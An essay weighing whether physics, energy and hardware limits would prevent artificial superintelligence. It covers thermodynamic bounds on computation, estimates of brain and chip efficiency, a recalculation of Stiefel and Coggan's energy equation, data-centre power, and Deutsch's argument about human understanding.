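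An ASI wouldn't need to reproduce its own hardware. It has to outperform people at intellectual tasks, and a machine can do that whether its chips come from robots or from human engineers in the Netherlands and Taiwan. Similarly, a physicist who can't smelt copper or grow wheat can still do physics because other people do those jobs.

Self-replication would be necessary if an ASI had to survive without people, since its chips would eventually fail and need replacing. It would also matter if an ASI needed far more hardware than human-run factories could supply.

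## How far are brains and chips from the limits set by physics?

How much hardware and power an ASI would need depends on how much computing a kilogram of matter or a joule of energy can do. Physics sets a maximum for each, and these limits apply equally to brains and chips because they don't depend on what a computer is made of.

### Heat, speed, memory and distance

The Landauer limit is the least energy that a computer must give off as heat when it erases one bit of information:

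E = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvins, or degrees above absolute zero, and ln 2 is about 0.69. At room temperature, E is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. Erasing a bit sets it to 0 whether it was 0 or 1 before. The basic laws of physics never turn two different states into the same state, so the difference has to remain somewhere. It ends up in the random motion of nearby molecules, which is heat.

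Computing without erasing bits has no such minimum heat. As Seth Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), von Neumann wrongly guessed in the 1950s that every logical operation had to give off this much heat. A NOT operation turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so it is reversible, meaning that the input can be worked out from the output. An AND operation outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from three different pairs of inputs, and information is lost. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer could carry out any computation with reversible operations alone. Such a computer would have to run very slowly to give off almost no heat, and it would still have to erase bits whenever it corrected an error. Brains and ordinary chips work irreversibly, so the Landauer limit applies to them.

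Energy also limits speed. According to the Margolus-Levitin theorem,

operations per second ≤ 2E / (π × ħ)

E is now the average energy in the computer, and ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10^-34 joule-seconds. Each operation has to move the computer into a state distinguishable from the last one, and a quantum system with less energy takes longer to do this. One joule allows at most 6 × 10^33 operations a second. Dividing the energy among more processors doesn't raise the total, because each processor then runs more slowly.

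Hans-Joachim Bremermann had already proposed a limit based on mass. It is the speed of light squared divided by the Planck constant, or about 1.4 × 10^50 bits per second per kilogram. Lloyd mentions criticisms of how Bremermann interpreted the uncertainty principle, but the Margolus-Levitin theorem gives a limit only four times higher for the same mass.

The Bekenstein bound limits how much information fits in a region of space:

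bits ≤ 2π × R × E / (ħ × c × ln 2)

R is the radius of a sphere around the region, E is the total energy inside it, including the energy of its mass, and c is the speed of light. For a kilogram of matter in a one-litre sphere, the bound is about 1.6 × 10^42 bits. Only a black hole reaches the bound, and ordinary matter can store far less.

Finally, the parts of a computer can't exchange information faster than light travels between them. This limits how closely the parts of a large machine can work together, though not how much they can do in total. Even so, light would cross a computer the size of the Earth in 43 milliseconds, less than the 50 milliseconds a signal in one of the brain's slower fibres can take to cross a head.

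### The most powerful possible kilogram

Lloyd calculated how much computing these limits allow in a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre, which he calls the "ultimate laptop". If all its mass were used as energy for computing, it could perform about 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second on about 2 × 10^31 bits. Each bit could change nearly ten billion times in the time light takes to cross the machine, so the machine's parts would have to work mostly independently.

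This is only an upper limit. To reach it, the computer would have to turn all its matter into energy and still control what every particle did. Its memory would be a plasma at about 600 million degrees, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. Correcting errors would be even harder. Even if the computer made only one error in ten billion operations, removing the errors would take about 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun gives off. Lloyd says there is "no guarantee" that anyone will ever reach these limits.

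He also made an estimate for ordinary matter. A kilogram contains around 10^25 atomic nuclei. If each one stored a bit and could change it 10^15 times a second, the total would be 10^40 operations a second. Physicists have stored bits on single nuclei, and small quantum computers have run as fast as the Margolus-Levitin theorem allows for the little energy they use. But nobody knows how to control that many nuclei at once, and getting data in and out would be slow. Reading even 10^23 bits one after another, at 10^12 bits a second, would take thousands of years.

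A leading AI chip performs around 4 × 10^15 operations a second, so engineers are far from the physical limits on speed and memory. Heat is a more serious constraint.

### What 20 watts could pay for

At body temperature, 310 kelvins, the Landauer limit is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. If a brain spent its entire 20 watts on erasing bits, with perfect efficiency, it could manage

20 / (3 × 10^-21) ≈ 7 × 10^21 erasures a second

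*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) uses four methods to estimate how fast a computer would have to be to perform tasks as well as a brain. It measures speed in FLOP per second, where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. One method uses the Landauer limit to set an upper bound. Carlsmith puts more trust in a method that adds up the computation needed to model the brain's parts. For example, working out when each neuron fires would take about 10^13 FLOP per second with very simple model neurons, 10^15 with a model that reproduces more kinds of firing, and 10^17 with one that includes the ion channels. Many models of learning would raise these figures only by a factor of two or so.

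Carlsmith finds it plausible that a computer would need 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second to perform tasks as well as the human brain. He thinks 10^15 is more likely than not to be enough, and gives less than a 10 percent chance that more than 10^21 is needed. He warns that there is no consensus, and that the right software might be very hard to create.

Dividing 7 × 10^21 erasures by 10^15 FLOP gives about 7 million erasures per FLOP. An erasure and a FLOP are different units, so this ratio doesn't show how much energy the brain wastes. Adding two 16-bit numbers and discarding the originals turns 32 bits into 16, which erases at least 16 bits, and ordinary logic gates erase many more in the intermediate steps. A reversible circuit could do the same sum without erasing anything. Carlsmith's figures also describe a computer that performs as well as a brain, and don't count what happens inside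 the brain itself.

Chips can be placed on the same rough scale. In a worked example, *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) assumes that AI chips perform 2.5 × 10^11 FLOP per joule during training, or 4 × 10^-12 joules per operation. That figure is for effective use, and a chip running at full speed on less precise numbers can use less energy per operation. For example, a chip that performs 4 × 10^15 operations a second and draws 1,000 watts would use 2.5 × 10^-13 joules per operation, which is still nearly 90 million times the Landauer limit for one bit.

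If a brain does the work of 10^15 FLOP per second on 20 watts, it uses 2 × 10^-14 joules per FLOP, about a twelfth as much as that chip. But if it does the work of only 10^13 FLOP per second, it uses 2 × 10^-12 joules per FLOP, and the chip is more efficient. Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by a factor of 10,000, so nobody knows whether brains are vastly more efficient than computers, as people often say.

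### Protein-making comes much closer to the limit

Some machinery inside cells is far more efficient than either. Kempes, Wolpert and colleagues (2017), in *The thermodynamic efficiency of computations made in cells across the range of life*, treated protein-making as a computation, because ribosomes follow their instructions so reliably. At each step, a ribosome has to pick one of the twenty amino acids. If all twenty are equally common, the least energy this can take is

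k × T × ln 20 ≈ 1.2 × 10^-20 joules

The cell uses four molecules of ATP, its energy carrier, for each amino acid. This comes to 3.2 × 10^-19 joules, about 26 times the calculated minimum. The calculation ignores the energy needed to gather loose molecules from the surrounding liquid, so the true minimum is higher and ribosomes use less than 26 times that amount.

Kempes and colleagues made a similar calculation for copying DNA, compared cells with the best supercomputers of the time, and cited an estimate for synapses. The table also includes figures for brains and chips, using the Landauer limit for erasing one bit as the minimum energy for a FLOP.

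| Process | Joules per step | Multiple of the minimum | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding an amino acid to a protein | 3.2 × 10^-19 | 26 | Kempes and colleagues |
| Copying one letter of DNA | 9.5 × 10^-19 | 165 | Kempes and colleagues |
| One synaptic operation | 3 × 10^-16 to 3 × 10^-13 | 100,000 to 100 million | Estimate cited by Kempes and colleagues |
| Brain, per FLOP | 2 × 10^-14 | 7 million | Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP per second, at 20 watts |
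| AI chip at full speed, per operation | 2.5 × 10^-13 | 90 million | 4 × 10^15 operations a second, at 1,000 watts |
| Supercomputer, per bit operation | 5.3 × 10^-13 | 180 million | Kempes and colleagues |
| AI chip in training, per FLOP | 4 × 10^-12 | 1.4 billion | Takahashi and Hayashi |

Evolution may not explain the ribosome's efficiency. Kempes and colleagues point out that most chemical processes that do the same job might be about as efficient. Whole cells can be less efficient than their ribosomes. The smallest bacteria use more than ten times as much energy for each useful amino acid as the largest, because most of the proteins they make replace damaged ones.

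Ribosomes show that matter at body temperature can process information using only a few dozen times the theoretical minimum energy. But they are slow, adding at most about 20 amino acids a second, and they don't have to send their results across a brain. The dispute over the brain's efficiency is largely about how much energy it takes to compute quickly and accurately and to send signals over a distance.

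### Is the brain close to the practical limit?

Yudkowsky claimed in 2021 that the brain uses about a million times more energy than thermodynamics requires. In *Brain Efficiency*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, Jacob Cannell argues that the brain is within a factor of about ten of the limit for a computer of its size. He thinks Yudkowsky's comparison leaves out most of what a useful computer has to do.

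Cannell argues that a switch using only the Landauer energy would end up in the wrong state half the time or take forever to change. He estimates that a usable bit needs between 0.1 electronvolts, which gives frequent errors, and 1 electronvolt, which gives very few. One electronvolt is 1.6 × 10^-19 joules, so this range is about 6 to 56 times the Landauer limit at room temperature. Ribosomes also fall within it, using roughly half an electronvolt per bit when they select amino acids.

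Sending a bit along a wire takes much more energy. Cannell models a wire as a row of elements, each about a nanometre long, and each element must use the minimum energy to pass the bit along. In this model, sending one bit one millimetre takes 10 to 100 femtojoules (10^-14 to 10^-13 joules), and the brain's wiring needs between 0.1 and 1 watt.

More precise synapses need more energy. A synapse strengthens or weakens a signal, which Cannell treats as multiplying it. The synapse does this with a flow of charged atoms, and random variation in their number makes the result less exact. Halving the error takes four times as many atoms, so a result accurate to 8 bits, or one part in 256, takes around 100,000. He estimates that all the brain's synapses together need at least another 0.1 to 1 watt. This brings the minimum for wiring and synapses to 0.2 to 2 watts, while he assumes the brain actually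 uses about 10 watts.

The model may also explain why brains use less energy than chips to run large networks. A chip has to fetch each weight from separate memory, which may be 3 centimetres away. Cannell calculates that reading the weights of a brain-sized network 100 times a second would take 300 kilowatts. A synapse stores a weight and uses it in the same place, so only the neurons' outputs have to travel far, and there are about 10,000 times fewer outputs than weights.

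*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, the main published reply, argues that Cannell's analysis of energy efficiency is flawed. Several commenters on *Brain Efficiency* objected to particular steps. One noted that representing a bit reliably may take a lot of energy, but a computer doesn't have to turn all of that energy into heat when it erases the bit. In principle, it could recover and reuse most of it.

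Cannell's treatment of wires drew the most specific criticism. Electrons behave as waves and can pass through a metal without using a set amount of energy for every nanometre. One commenter gave the example of an Ethernet cable that carries 10 billion bits a second in each direction over 100 metres, using 2 to 5 watts at each end. That is 2 to 5 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, which is below the bottom of Cannell's range. Cannell accepted that a wire doesn't need an electron for every nanometre, but said that longer segments would need higher voltages to work reliably. He also pointed out that his model correctly predicts the capacitance of ordinary wires, which determines how much energy it takes to charge them.

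That is good evidence that his estimate of the energy ordinary wiring uses is about right, but the Ethernet cable suggests that physics allows wiring that uses less. Cannell says that light and superconductors could carry signals with far less loss. He excludes them because optical parts are too bulky for short connections inside a chip and superconductors are impractical for now. His limit therefore applies only to machines with brain-like wiring and signals that use up their energy.

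Cannell's figure for synapses depends heavily on how precise they need to be. He cites measurements that average about 5 bits in one brain region, and by his own reasoning, 5-bit precision takes 1/64 as many atoms as 8-bit precision. He replies that a minority of very precise synapses use most of the energy. That may be true, but nobody has shown that thinking requires such precision. Critics have also asked why synapses need to pump thousands of molecules and ions in and out at all.

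A brain could have perfectly efficient synapses and still use a wasteful method. Another commenter objected that comparing the brain with the hardware needed to run a brain-like network shows only that the brain is good at running that kind of network. Some other method might solve the same problems with far fewer operations. Cannell answers that he is asking how close the brain comes to known physical limits, and that a system able to do everything a brain does would be unlikely to need much less energy on conventional hardware. His case about the hardware is reasonable, but the Landauer limit can't be used to work out how many operations a problem requires.

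### Intelligence per joule

Some researchers have tried to include the quality of the method by measuring intelligence itself against energy. Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, replaces Legg and Hutter's infinite set of tasks with a finite list, gives each task a weight, and adds up how well a system performs. Dividing the system's power use by this score gives its watts per intelligence, Φ. Perrier derives a minimum:

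Φ ≥ (k × T × ln 2 × F) / (α × τ)

F, the hardware's overhead, is how many times more energy the hardware uses than the Landauer limit requires. τ is how long the system runs, and α is the most intelligence that one irreversible operation can produce. Engineers can therefore improve a system by reducing its overhead or by finding an algorithm that gets more intelligence out of each operation.

The formula gives no number because nobody knows α. It also assumes that intelligence can't increase faster than the number of irreversible operations. Perrier justifies this by arguing that planning involves merging possible futures and forgetting the rejected ones, which destroys information. But Bennett showed that a computer can in principle perform any computation reversibly, so the assumption describes practical machines better than theoretically possible ones. Perrier acknowledges that it is unclear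 how far the approach generalizes.

Takahashi and Hayashi measure how many bits of lasting knowledge about its surroundings a system gains per joule, and how many bits of control over them it can exercise per joule. If a system has to reuse its memory, the Landauer limit at room temperature sets a scale of about 3.5 × 10^20 bits per joule. The condition about memory is necessary because a system with an endless supply of blank memory could copy information into it reversibly using almost no energy, since the energy to blank the memory would have been spent outside the system.

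One example compares two language models trained on the same text, one with 410 million weights and one with a billion. On a standard reading test, the larger model used 2.98 bits to encode each token and the smaller one used 3.44. Over a billion tokens, the difference saves about 450 million bits. Training the larger model took an estimated 4.4 billion joules more, so the saving was about 0.1 bits per extra joule.

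That is more than 21 powers of ten below the Landauer scale, but the gap doesn't measure how much better AI could get. A test of two billion tokens would have doubled the result without changing either model. Takahashi and Hayashi say such numbers are useful only for comparing systems under the same conditions.

### A limit on efficiency is not a limit on intelligence

If Cannell is right that the brain is nearly the best possible computer for its size and power, that would limit what anyone could do with 20 watts. That limit would not apply to a machine with a gigawatt, which is 50 million times as much power.

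People can't raise their brains' power use much by thinking harder. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think?* (2025) describes a research review by the neuroscientist Sharna Jamadar and her colleagues, which found that the brain uses only about 5 percent more energy during demanding mental tasks than at rest. A person concentrating as hard as possible therefore uses roughly one extra watt.

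Cannell agrees that a computer can use much more energy than a brain, but he doubts that this would make it much faster. A brain-sized network would need about 1,000 ordinary AI chips to fit in memory, and those chips could then run about 1,000 copies of it at the brain's speed. As with today's language models, more chips would only add more copies.

Hardware that stored its weights where it used them, as synapses do, would have more freedom in how fast it could run. Cannell estimates that such an artificial brain would use about 10 watts at the speed of a real one, 10 kilowatts at a thousand times that speed, and 10 megawatts at a million times. He objects that a brain-sized version running at the highest speed would get hotter than the surface of the Sun, but this assumes it could lose heat only by radiation from its surface. Both brains and computers use flowing liquids to carry heat away.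 One commenter calculated that water moving at 100 metres a second through pipes with a total cross-section of 100 square centimetres could remove 400 megawatts of heat.

Nobody has built a machine like this, and pumping water through it at that speed would be a very hard engineering problem. The thousandfold version is much less extreme. Even if no computer could ever use energy more efficiently than a brain, each of these machines would need only 10 kilowatts, so a gigawatt could run 100,000 of them.

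## Would a superintelligence need too much energy or hardware to build?

A machine as efficient as a brain could do a lot of computation with a gigawatt. But Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, estimate that computers are 27 trillion times less efficient than brains, so an ASI built from existing kinds of chip would need far more power than any country has. They accept that ASI is possible in principle but argue that it isn't feasible with semiconductors.

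### The Erasi equation

They call their formula the Erasi equation, for "Energy Requirement for Artificial SuperIntelligence":

E_ASI = E_brain × f × G × s

E_brain is the power of one human brain, which the paper puts at 12 watts. f is how many times more energy a computer uses than a brain for the same computation. G is the number of people the ASI has to match, and s is how many times better than them it has to be. The paper sets G at 8 billion, the world's population, because people achieve most things in groups. It sets s at 3 because a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's.

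The value of f comes from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse's brain in great biological detail. Simulating 10 million neurons took 270 kilowatts, and the supercomputer needed more than eight hours to get through one second of the neurons' activity. Stiefel and Coggan scale this up as follows:

1. A human brain has about 10,000 times as many neurons, so simulating it would take 2.7 gigawatts.
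2. Comparing this with 12 watts, they report that a brain is 9 × 10^8 times more efficient.
3. The simulation runs about 30,000 times slower than a real brain, so they multiply by 30,000 and get f = 2.7 × 10^13.

The equation then gives

12 × (2.7 × 10^13) × (8 × 10^9) × 3 ≈ 7.8 × 10^24 watts

This is about 2 percent of the Sun's output and trillions of times the generating capacity of the United States, which they put at 1.2 × 10^12 watts. An ASI only three times better than one person would still need about 800 times US capacity.

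The second step contains a mistake. Dividing 2.7 gigawatts by 12 watts gives 2.25 × 10^8, so f should be about 6.8 × 10^12, a quarter of the published figure. Correcting this makes little difference, because one mind would still need 200 times American capacity.

### Replacing the brain simulation

The bigger problem is that f measures the resources needed to simulate a brain's biology, which may be very different from those needed to think. The same method can make brains look extremely inefficient. If a person worked out by hand what an AI chip does, at one operation every ten seconds, reproducing one second of the chip's work would take more than a billion years, and the person's brain would use nearly 500 trillion times as much energy as the chip. That wouldn't show that brains are too inefficient to do anything a chip can do.

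Stiefel and Coggan agree that a machine doesn't have to copy the brain's structure, and they consider a 1,000-fold saving from leaving out biological detail. But they argue that the machine would have to do as much computation as a brain does, and that very simple model neurons won't be enough.

Their own figures suggest that the simulation does far more computation than the brain. It would need about 4 × 10^23 FLOP for each second of human thought, while the Landauer limit allows a 12-watt brain only about 4 × 10^21 bit erasures a second. The comparison is rough, but much of the simulation's arithmetic probably tracks molecules and voltages.

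A better way to estimate f is to compare the energy a machine and a person use on the same task. In *Where Does the Energy Go?*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the energy an AI agent used on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems. The agent was a language model with 27 billion weights that worked through each task in steps and used software tools. The whole server, including its fans and power supply, drew 1,406 watts on average and used about 2,989 kilojoules per task.

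The developers who screened this benchmark judged that most of its tasks would take a programmer an hour or less. If the average is half an hour, a 12-watt brain uses 21.6 kilojoules per task, and

f = 2,989 / 21.6 ≈ 140

The table shows what the Erasi equation gives for each value of f, with s still set at 3.

| Basis for f | f | Watts to surpass one person | Watts to surpass 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
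| Stiefel and Coggan, as published | 2.7 × 10^13 | 9.7 × 10^14 | 7.8 × 10^24 |
| With the division corrected | 6.8 × 10^12 | 2.4 × 10^14 | 1.9 × 10^24 |
| Corrected, with the saving of 1,000 | 6.8 × 10^9 | 2.4 × 10^11 | 1.9 × 10^21 |
| Coding agent measured by Luo and colleagues | 140 | 5,000 | 4.0 × 10^13 |

Replacing f reduces the answer by a factor of nearly 200 billion, so Stiefel and Coggan's conclusion depends almost entirely on the brain simulation. When the division is done correctly, even their own thousandfold saving reduces the requirement for a single mind to a fifth of American capacity.

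The figure of 140 is rough. It would be higher if the agent failed at many of the tasks, and half as high if the tasks took people an hour. Milkweed, in *Compute as People*, a personal newsletter, estimates that one H100, a widely used AI chip, does an hour of expert labour in half an hour on tasks that models can already do. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so f is about 30 for the chip alone.

Energy use also depends on how people run the model. Luo and colleagues found that a server running a single agent used 63 times as much energy per token as when it answered many requests at once. A company running thousands of agents together could therefore save some of that energy. *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents* (2026) found that storing weights with only 4 bits usually saves energy per token, but can make a model need so many extra tokens that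 it uses up to 3.5 times as much energy per finished task. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference* says the number of tokens per unit of useful work is poorly measured and could determine whether energy becomes a serious constraint.

The main weakness of these estimates is that they only cover work machines can already do. Stiefel and Coggan don't count success in limited domains as evidence of human-level intelligence, and fixing software is a limited domain. The recalculation therefore shows that the Erasi equation gives no good reason to think an ASI would need more power than a country can generate, but not that 5 kilowatts would be enough.

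Even with an f of 140, surpassing all 8 billion people would take 40 trillion watts, about twice as much power as humanity uses for everything. But an ASI doesn't have to replace every brain on Earth, many of which are asleep at any moment. Google DeepMind's standard asks it to beat tens of thousands of experts in a tenth of the time. With 50,000 experts, and a factor of 10 for speed in place of s, the equation gives

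12 × 140 × 50,000 × 10 = 840 million watts

That would take about 600,000 servers like the one Luo and colleagues used, each with two AI chips. This estimate assumes that the work divides perfectly among them and that the software is good enough, which today's software isn't.

### How many minds could one data centre run?

Data centres of about that size already exist. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that xAI's Colossus 2 has 946 megawatts of power for its computers, more than the city of San Diego uses on average. The largest site, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, has about 1,037 megawatts. These estimates are usually within a factor of 1.4 of the true capacity, and a site doesn't always use its full capacity.

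The 946 megawatts that the Colossus 2 data center can use would power 47 million human brains at 20 watts each. A brain uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in the roughly 20 years a person takes to grow up and get an education, and Colossus 2 could use that much in 13 seconds.

Neither comparison shows how many minds Colossus 2 could run, because that depends on how much computing each mind needs. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 480,000 H100s for running its models in 2025, enough for about 10^25 FLOP a day. It uses three methods to estimate how many human workers this could match, and they give very different numbers. Assuming that a brain performs 10^15 FLOP per second gives about 100,000 workers. Comparing the tokens GPT-5 needed for software tasks with the time people took gives 2.4 to 24 million. Comparing the model's total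 output with the speed of human thought, about 380 words a minute, gives 80 million. Epoch AI settles on 7 million, with a range from 400,000 to around 300 million. These workers could do only the tasks that AI can already do.

Training a leading AI model takes far more energy than a human brain uses in 20 years of learning. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports Huang's statement that OpenAI trained its Astra model on 100,000 Grace Blackwell chips. If each chip and its share of the server drew 1.4 kilowatts for 100 days, training used about 340 gigawatt-hours, as much as 96,000 brains use in 20 years. But a model needs to be trained only once, however many copies developers run.

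### Have chips stopped improving?

In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist known for making AI models run on less memory, argues that hardware is close to its limits. A chip's arithmetic takes fewer resources as transistors shrink, but the data still has to travel, and he says the resources needed to move it grow with the square of the distance. Chips keep some data in small memories called caches. Larger caches use the same technology as small ones, but they are slower because they are further from the circuits that do the arithmetic. He says engineers could easily add more of these circuits to a chip, but couldn't supply them with data.

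He also argues that AI chips stopped getting much better for their price around 2018. Since then, manufacturers have relied on improvements they can make only once, such as faster memory, circuits for multiplying tables of numbers, and less precise numbers. Going from 16 bits to 8 and then to 4 made arithmetic more efficient each time, but he thinks any further reduction would lose as much as it gained. He expects improvements in how engineers connect chips to run out in 2026 or 2027.

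This matters because, in his view, each equal improvement in AI performance takes several times as much computing as the last. Better chips used to cover much of that increase. Without them, developers have to buy more chips, and he concluded in December 2025 that there was "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling left". He also counts physical work as part of AGI, so some of his case concerns the difficulty of building useful robots and doesn't apply to a machine that only has to think.

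Dan Fu replied the same month. He leads a team at Together AI that writes kernels, the low-level programs that run on AI chips. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), he pointed out that major training runs often use only about 20 percent of the arithmetic their chips could do, and that models answering users often use less than 10 percent. He also called models a "lagging indicator", because developers had trained the models of 2025 on older hardware and had yet to use clusters of more than 100,000 of the latest chips.

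Fu's first point is weaker than it seems. Raising chip use from 20 to 100 percent would make training five times faster, but only once, like the improvements Dettmers lists. Much of the unused capacity is also idle because the chips are waiting for data, which is Dettmers's complaint. Fu's second point has held up better. Astra is the kind of model he said was still to come, and Roytburg reports that Huang called it AGI. Huang sells the chips, so his verdict proves little, but the plateau Dettmers thought he might be seeing in late 2025 had not arrived by autumn 2026.

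Hardware trends give each of them some support. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* forecast that Colossus 2 would reach the equivalent of 1.4 million H100s in 2026, up from 100,000 at the leading sites in mid-2024. At 1.4 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the server, each of the older sites would have drawn about 140 megawatts. Colossus 2 would have 14 times as much computing capacity for about seven times as much power. Efficiency would roughly double, but most of the growth would come from building bigger sites.

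In *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI* (2026), the computer architect John Hennessy agrees with Dettmers about some of the obstacles. He shows that new generations of chip technology are taking longer to arrive, and that demand for computing is growing about twice as fast as AI chips improve. He also sees the speed at which memory delivers data as a limit.

Dettmers has predicted a hardware limit before. As a doctoral student, posting on a forum as tim_dettmers, he expected computers to reach their physical limits "within a couple of years" and thought at most a hundredfold increase in capability was realistic. A reader in *Comments on "The Singularity is Nowhere Near"* pointed out that computers could already do 10^18 operations a second, and asked whether he meant that a thousandfold increase might never come. If Colossus 2 has the equivalent of 1.4 million H100s, it can do about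 1.4 × 10^21 operations a second, although it uses less precise numbers and far more chips. His later forecast may still turn out better, since its two-year period began in December 2025 and runs to the end of 2027.

Better software can also make AI more capable without better chips, as Dettmers's own work shows. In *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (2026), he describes a small model that solved almost none of the problems in SWE-bench because it kept miscopying function names. After he added a program that matched each misspelled name to the closest real one, the model solved 7 percent. Fixing other small errors raised that to 24 percent, about the same as OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o at the time.

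### Hardware that works more like a brain

Dettmers also wrote in his forum comment that the brain's computing density is many orders of magnitude higher than that of any classical computer people will ever design. If so, physics allows much better hardware than today's chips, and the obstacle is manufacturing it.

Neuromorphic chips are modeled partly on the brain. For example, they store weights close to where they are used. In 2023 IBM reported that its NorthPole chip was 25 times more energy-efficient at recognizing images than an AI chip made with similar manufacturing technology. NorthPole avoids much of the data movement that Dettmers describes, but it has only 224 megabytes of memory. A model with a terabyte of weights would need about 4,500 NorthPole chips, and data would have to move between them.

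Intel's Hala Point, announced in 2024, has 1.15 billion artificial neurons and draws at most 2,600 watts. Enough of these machines to match the number of neurons in a human brain would need about 200 kilowatts. That is 10,000 times what a brain uses, but hundreds of millions of times less than Stiefel and Coggan's simulation would need to run as fast as a brain. Hala Point needs less power than the simulation largely because its neurons are much simpler, and nobody knows how to make a network of them think like a person.

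Ordinary chips may already use less energy than brains for some tasks. *More than MACs* (2025) divides the brain's power by the speed of conversation to get about 6 joules per word, and finds that language models on Nvidia's H100 and B100 chips use less per word. The brain also does much else during conversation, and a model may need many more words than a person to solve a problem. Still, the result weakens the case that only neuromorphic hardware can match the brain's efficiency.

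Stiefel and Coggan think efficient AGI might have to use organic molecules, perhaps with living neurons. In 2022 Brett Kagan and colleagues grew about 800,000 human or mouse neurons on a set of electrodes and connected them to a simplified version of the video game Pong. The neurons received a regular signal when they hit the ball and a random one when they missed, and their rallies became longer within five minutes. At the rate neurons in a brain use energy, 800,000 of them would need about 0.2 milliwatts, far less than the equipment that keeps them alive and reads their signals. But playing Pong slightly better is very far from doing intellectual work, and ordinary computers have played Pong easily for decades.

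### Waste heat

In the long run, heat would limit how much computing could be done on Earth. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, explain that almost all the energy a computer uses ends up as heat, which the planet can lose only by radiating it into space. Fossil fuels and nuclear power add heat to the planet by releasing energy that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel. Solar and wind power mostly redirect energy the Sun has already supplied, although dark solar panels can absorb sunlight that pale ground would have reflected.

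Zhu and Zhu expect this limit to become the main constraint on AI in the coming decades, but they don't calculate it. A rough estimate follows from the Stefan-Boltzmann law, under which the heat an object radiates is proportional to the fourth power of its temperature. Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight and radiates the same amount from an average effective temperature of 255 kelvins. To make it one degree warmer, people would have to add

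4 × (1 / 255) × 1.2 × 10^17 ≈ 1.9 × 10^15 watts

That is about 100 times humanity's present energy use, or the power used by nearly two million gigawatt-sized data centres. Feedbacks such as melting ice would lower the figure, and Zhu and Zhu warn that the climate could change abruptly before then. Stiefel and Coggan's 7.8 × 10^24 watts would heat the Earth's surface to about 23,000 degrees, about four times as hot as the Sun's surface. The 840-megawatt machine would warm the planet by less than a millionth of a degree.

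Moving data centres into space would keep their heat away from the Earth, but cooling them is harder there because a vacuum carries no heat away by contact. Zhu and Zhu say that machines of several gigawatts would need several square kilometres of radiators.

Data centres could reach the limit on Earth sooner if their power use grew exponentially. If data centres drawing 100 gigawatts in total doubled their power use every year, they would release 1.9 × 10^15 watts of heat after about 14 years. In less than four years, they would need as much electricity as the United States can now generate.

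## Is there room for intelligence above the human level?

Enough power and hardware for an ASI would be little use if no mind could be much better than a human one. The fifth premise of the argument from the brain is that intelligence above the human level is possible and worth having. David Deutsch expects computers to think as people do one day, but doubts they could ever think thoughts beyond us.

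### Universal explainers

Deutsch, in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), uses his idea that people are universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything understandable, to answer the fear that humans would be to an artificial mind as insects are to humans. His argument goes like this:

1. All thinking is a form of computation.
2. Any computer with a universal set of elementary operations can carry out the computations of any other.
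3. The human brain has such a set.
4. So people can think anything that an AGI can, if they have enough time and memory.
5. Technology can give people the extra speed and memory.

Deutsch also draws on the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that people create knowledge by guessing explanations and then criticizing their guesses. Deutsch thinks anything that thinks must work this way. Our ancestors needed this ability even to copy one another. Someone who watched a neighbour cut a groove in a piece of wood and gather dry kindling had to guess why. Deutsch says no other living ape can copy new and complex behaviour like this, so he sees a difference in kind between other apes and people, but none between people and anything above them.

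The weak point is step 4, because carrying out a computation is different from understanding it. Someone who worked through a chess program with pencil and paper would find an excellent move without knowing why it was good. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern imagines an ant with billions of years and galaxies full of notebooks. The ant might eventually work out how human civilization functions, but the understanding would be in the notebooks rather than the ant.

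Deutsch could reply that someone who only follows instructions isn't trying to explain anything. The person could instead study the chess program for a simpler account of why the move works. Often there is one, but nobody has proved that there always is, or that it would be simple enough for a human brain to hold. In 1976, for example, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any flat map, using a computer to check well over a thousand cases. Mathematicians understand the plan of the proof and could check any single case by hand. Whether anyone understands why all the cases work depends on what "understand" means. Turing and Church defined computation precisely enough to show that their definitions agreed, but nobody has defined explanation that precisely.

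The astronomer Martin Rees suspects that some of reality is beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* agrees with Rees, arguing that natural selection designed us to reproduce, not to understand black holes. But we discovered quantum theory, which natural selection didn't design us to do either. The article argues more convincingly that physicists accept quantum theory because its predictions are accurate, but still disagree about what it means. Their disagreement might reflect a limit on human understanding, or just an unfinished science.

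### What speed and memory could add

Even if Deutsch is right, differences in speed and memory could be enormous. *What are the limits of superintelligence?*, a forum post, suggests that a simulated human running at 64 times normal speed could count as superintelligent. It could do forty years' work in seven and a half months. Yudkowsky and Soares think physics allows a mind 10,000 times faster than a person.

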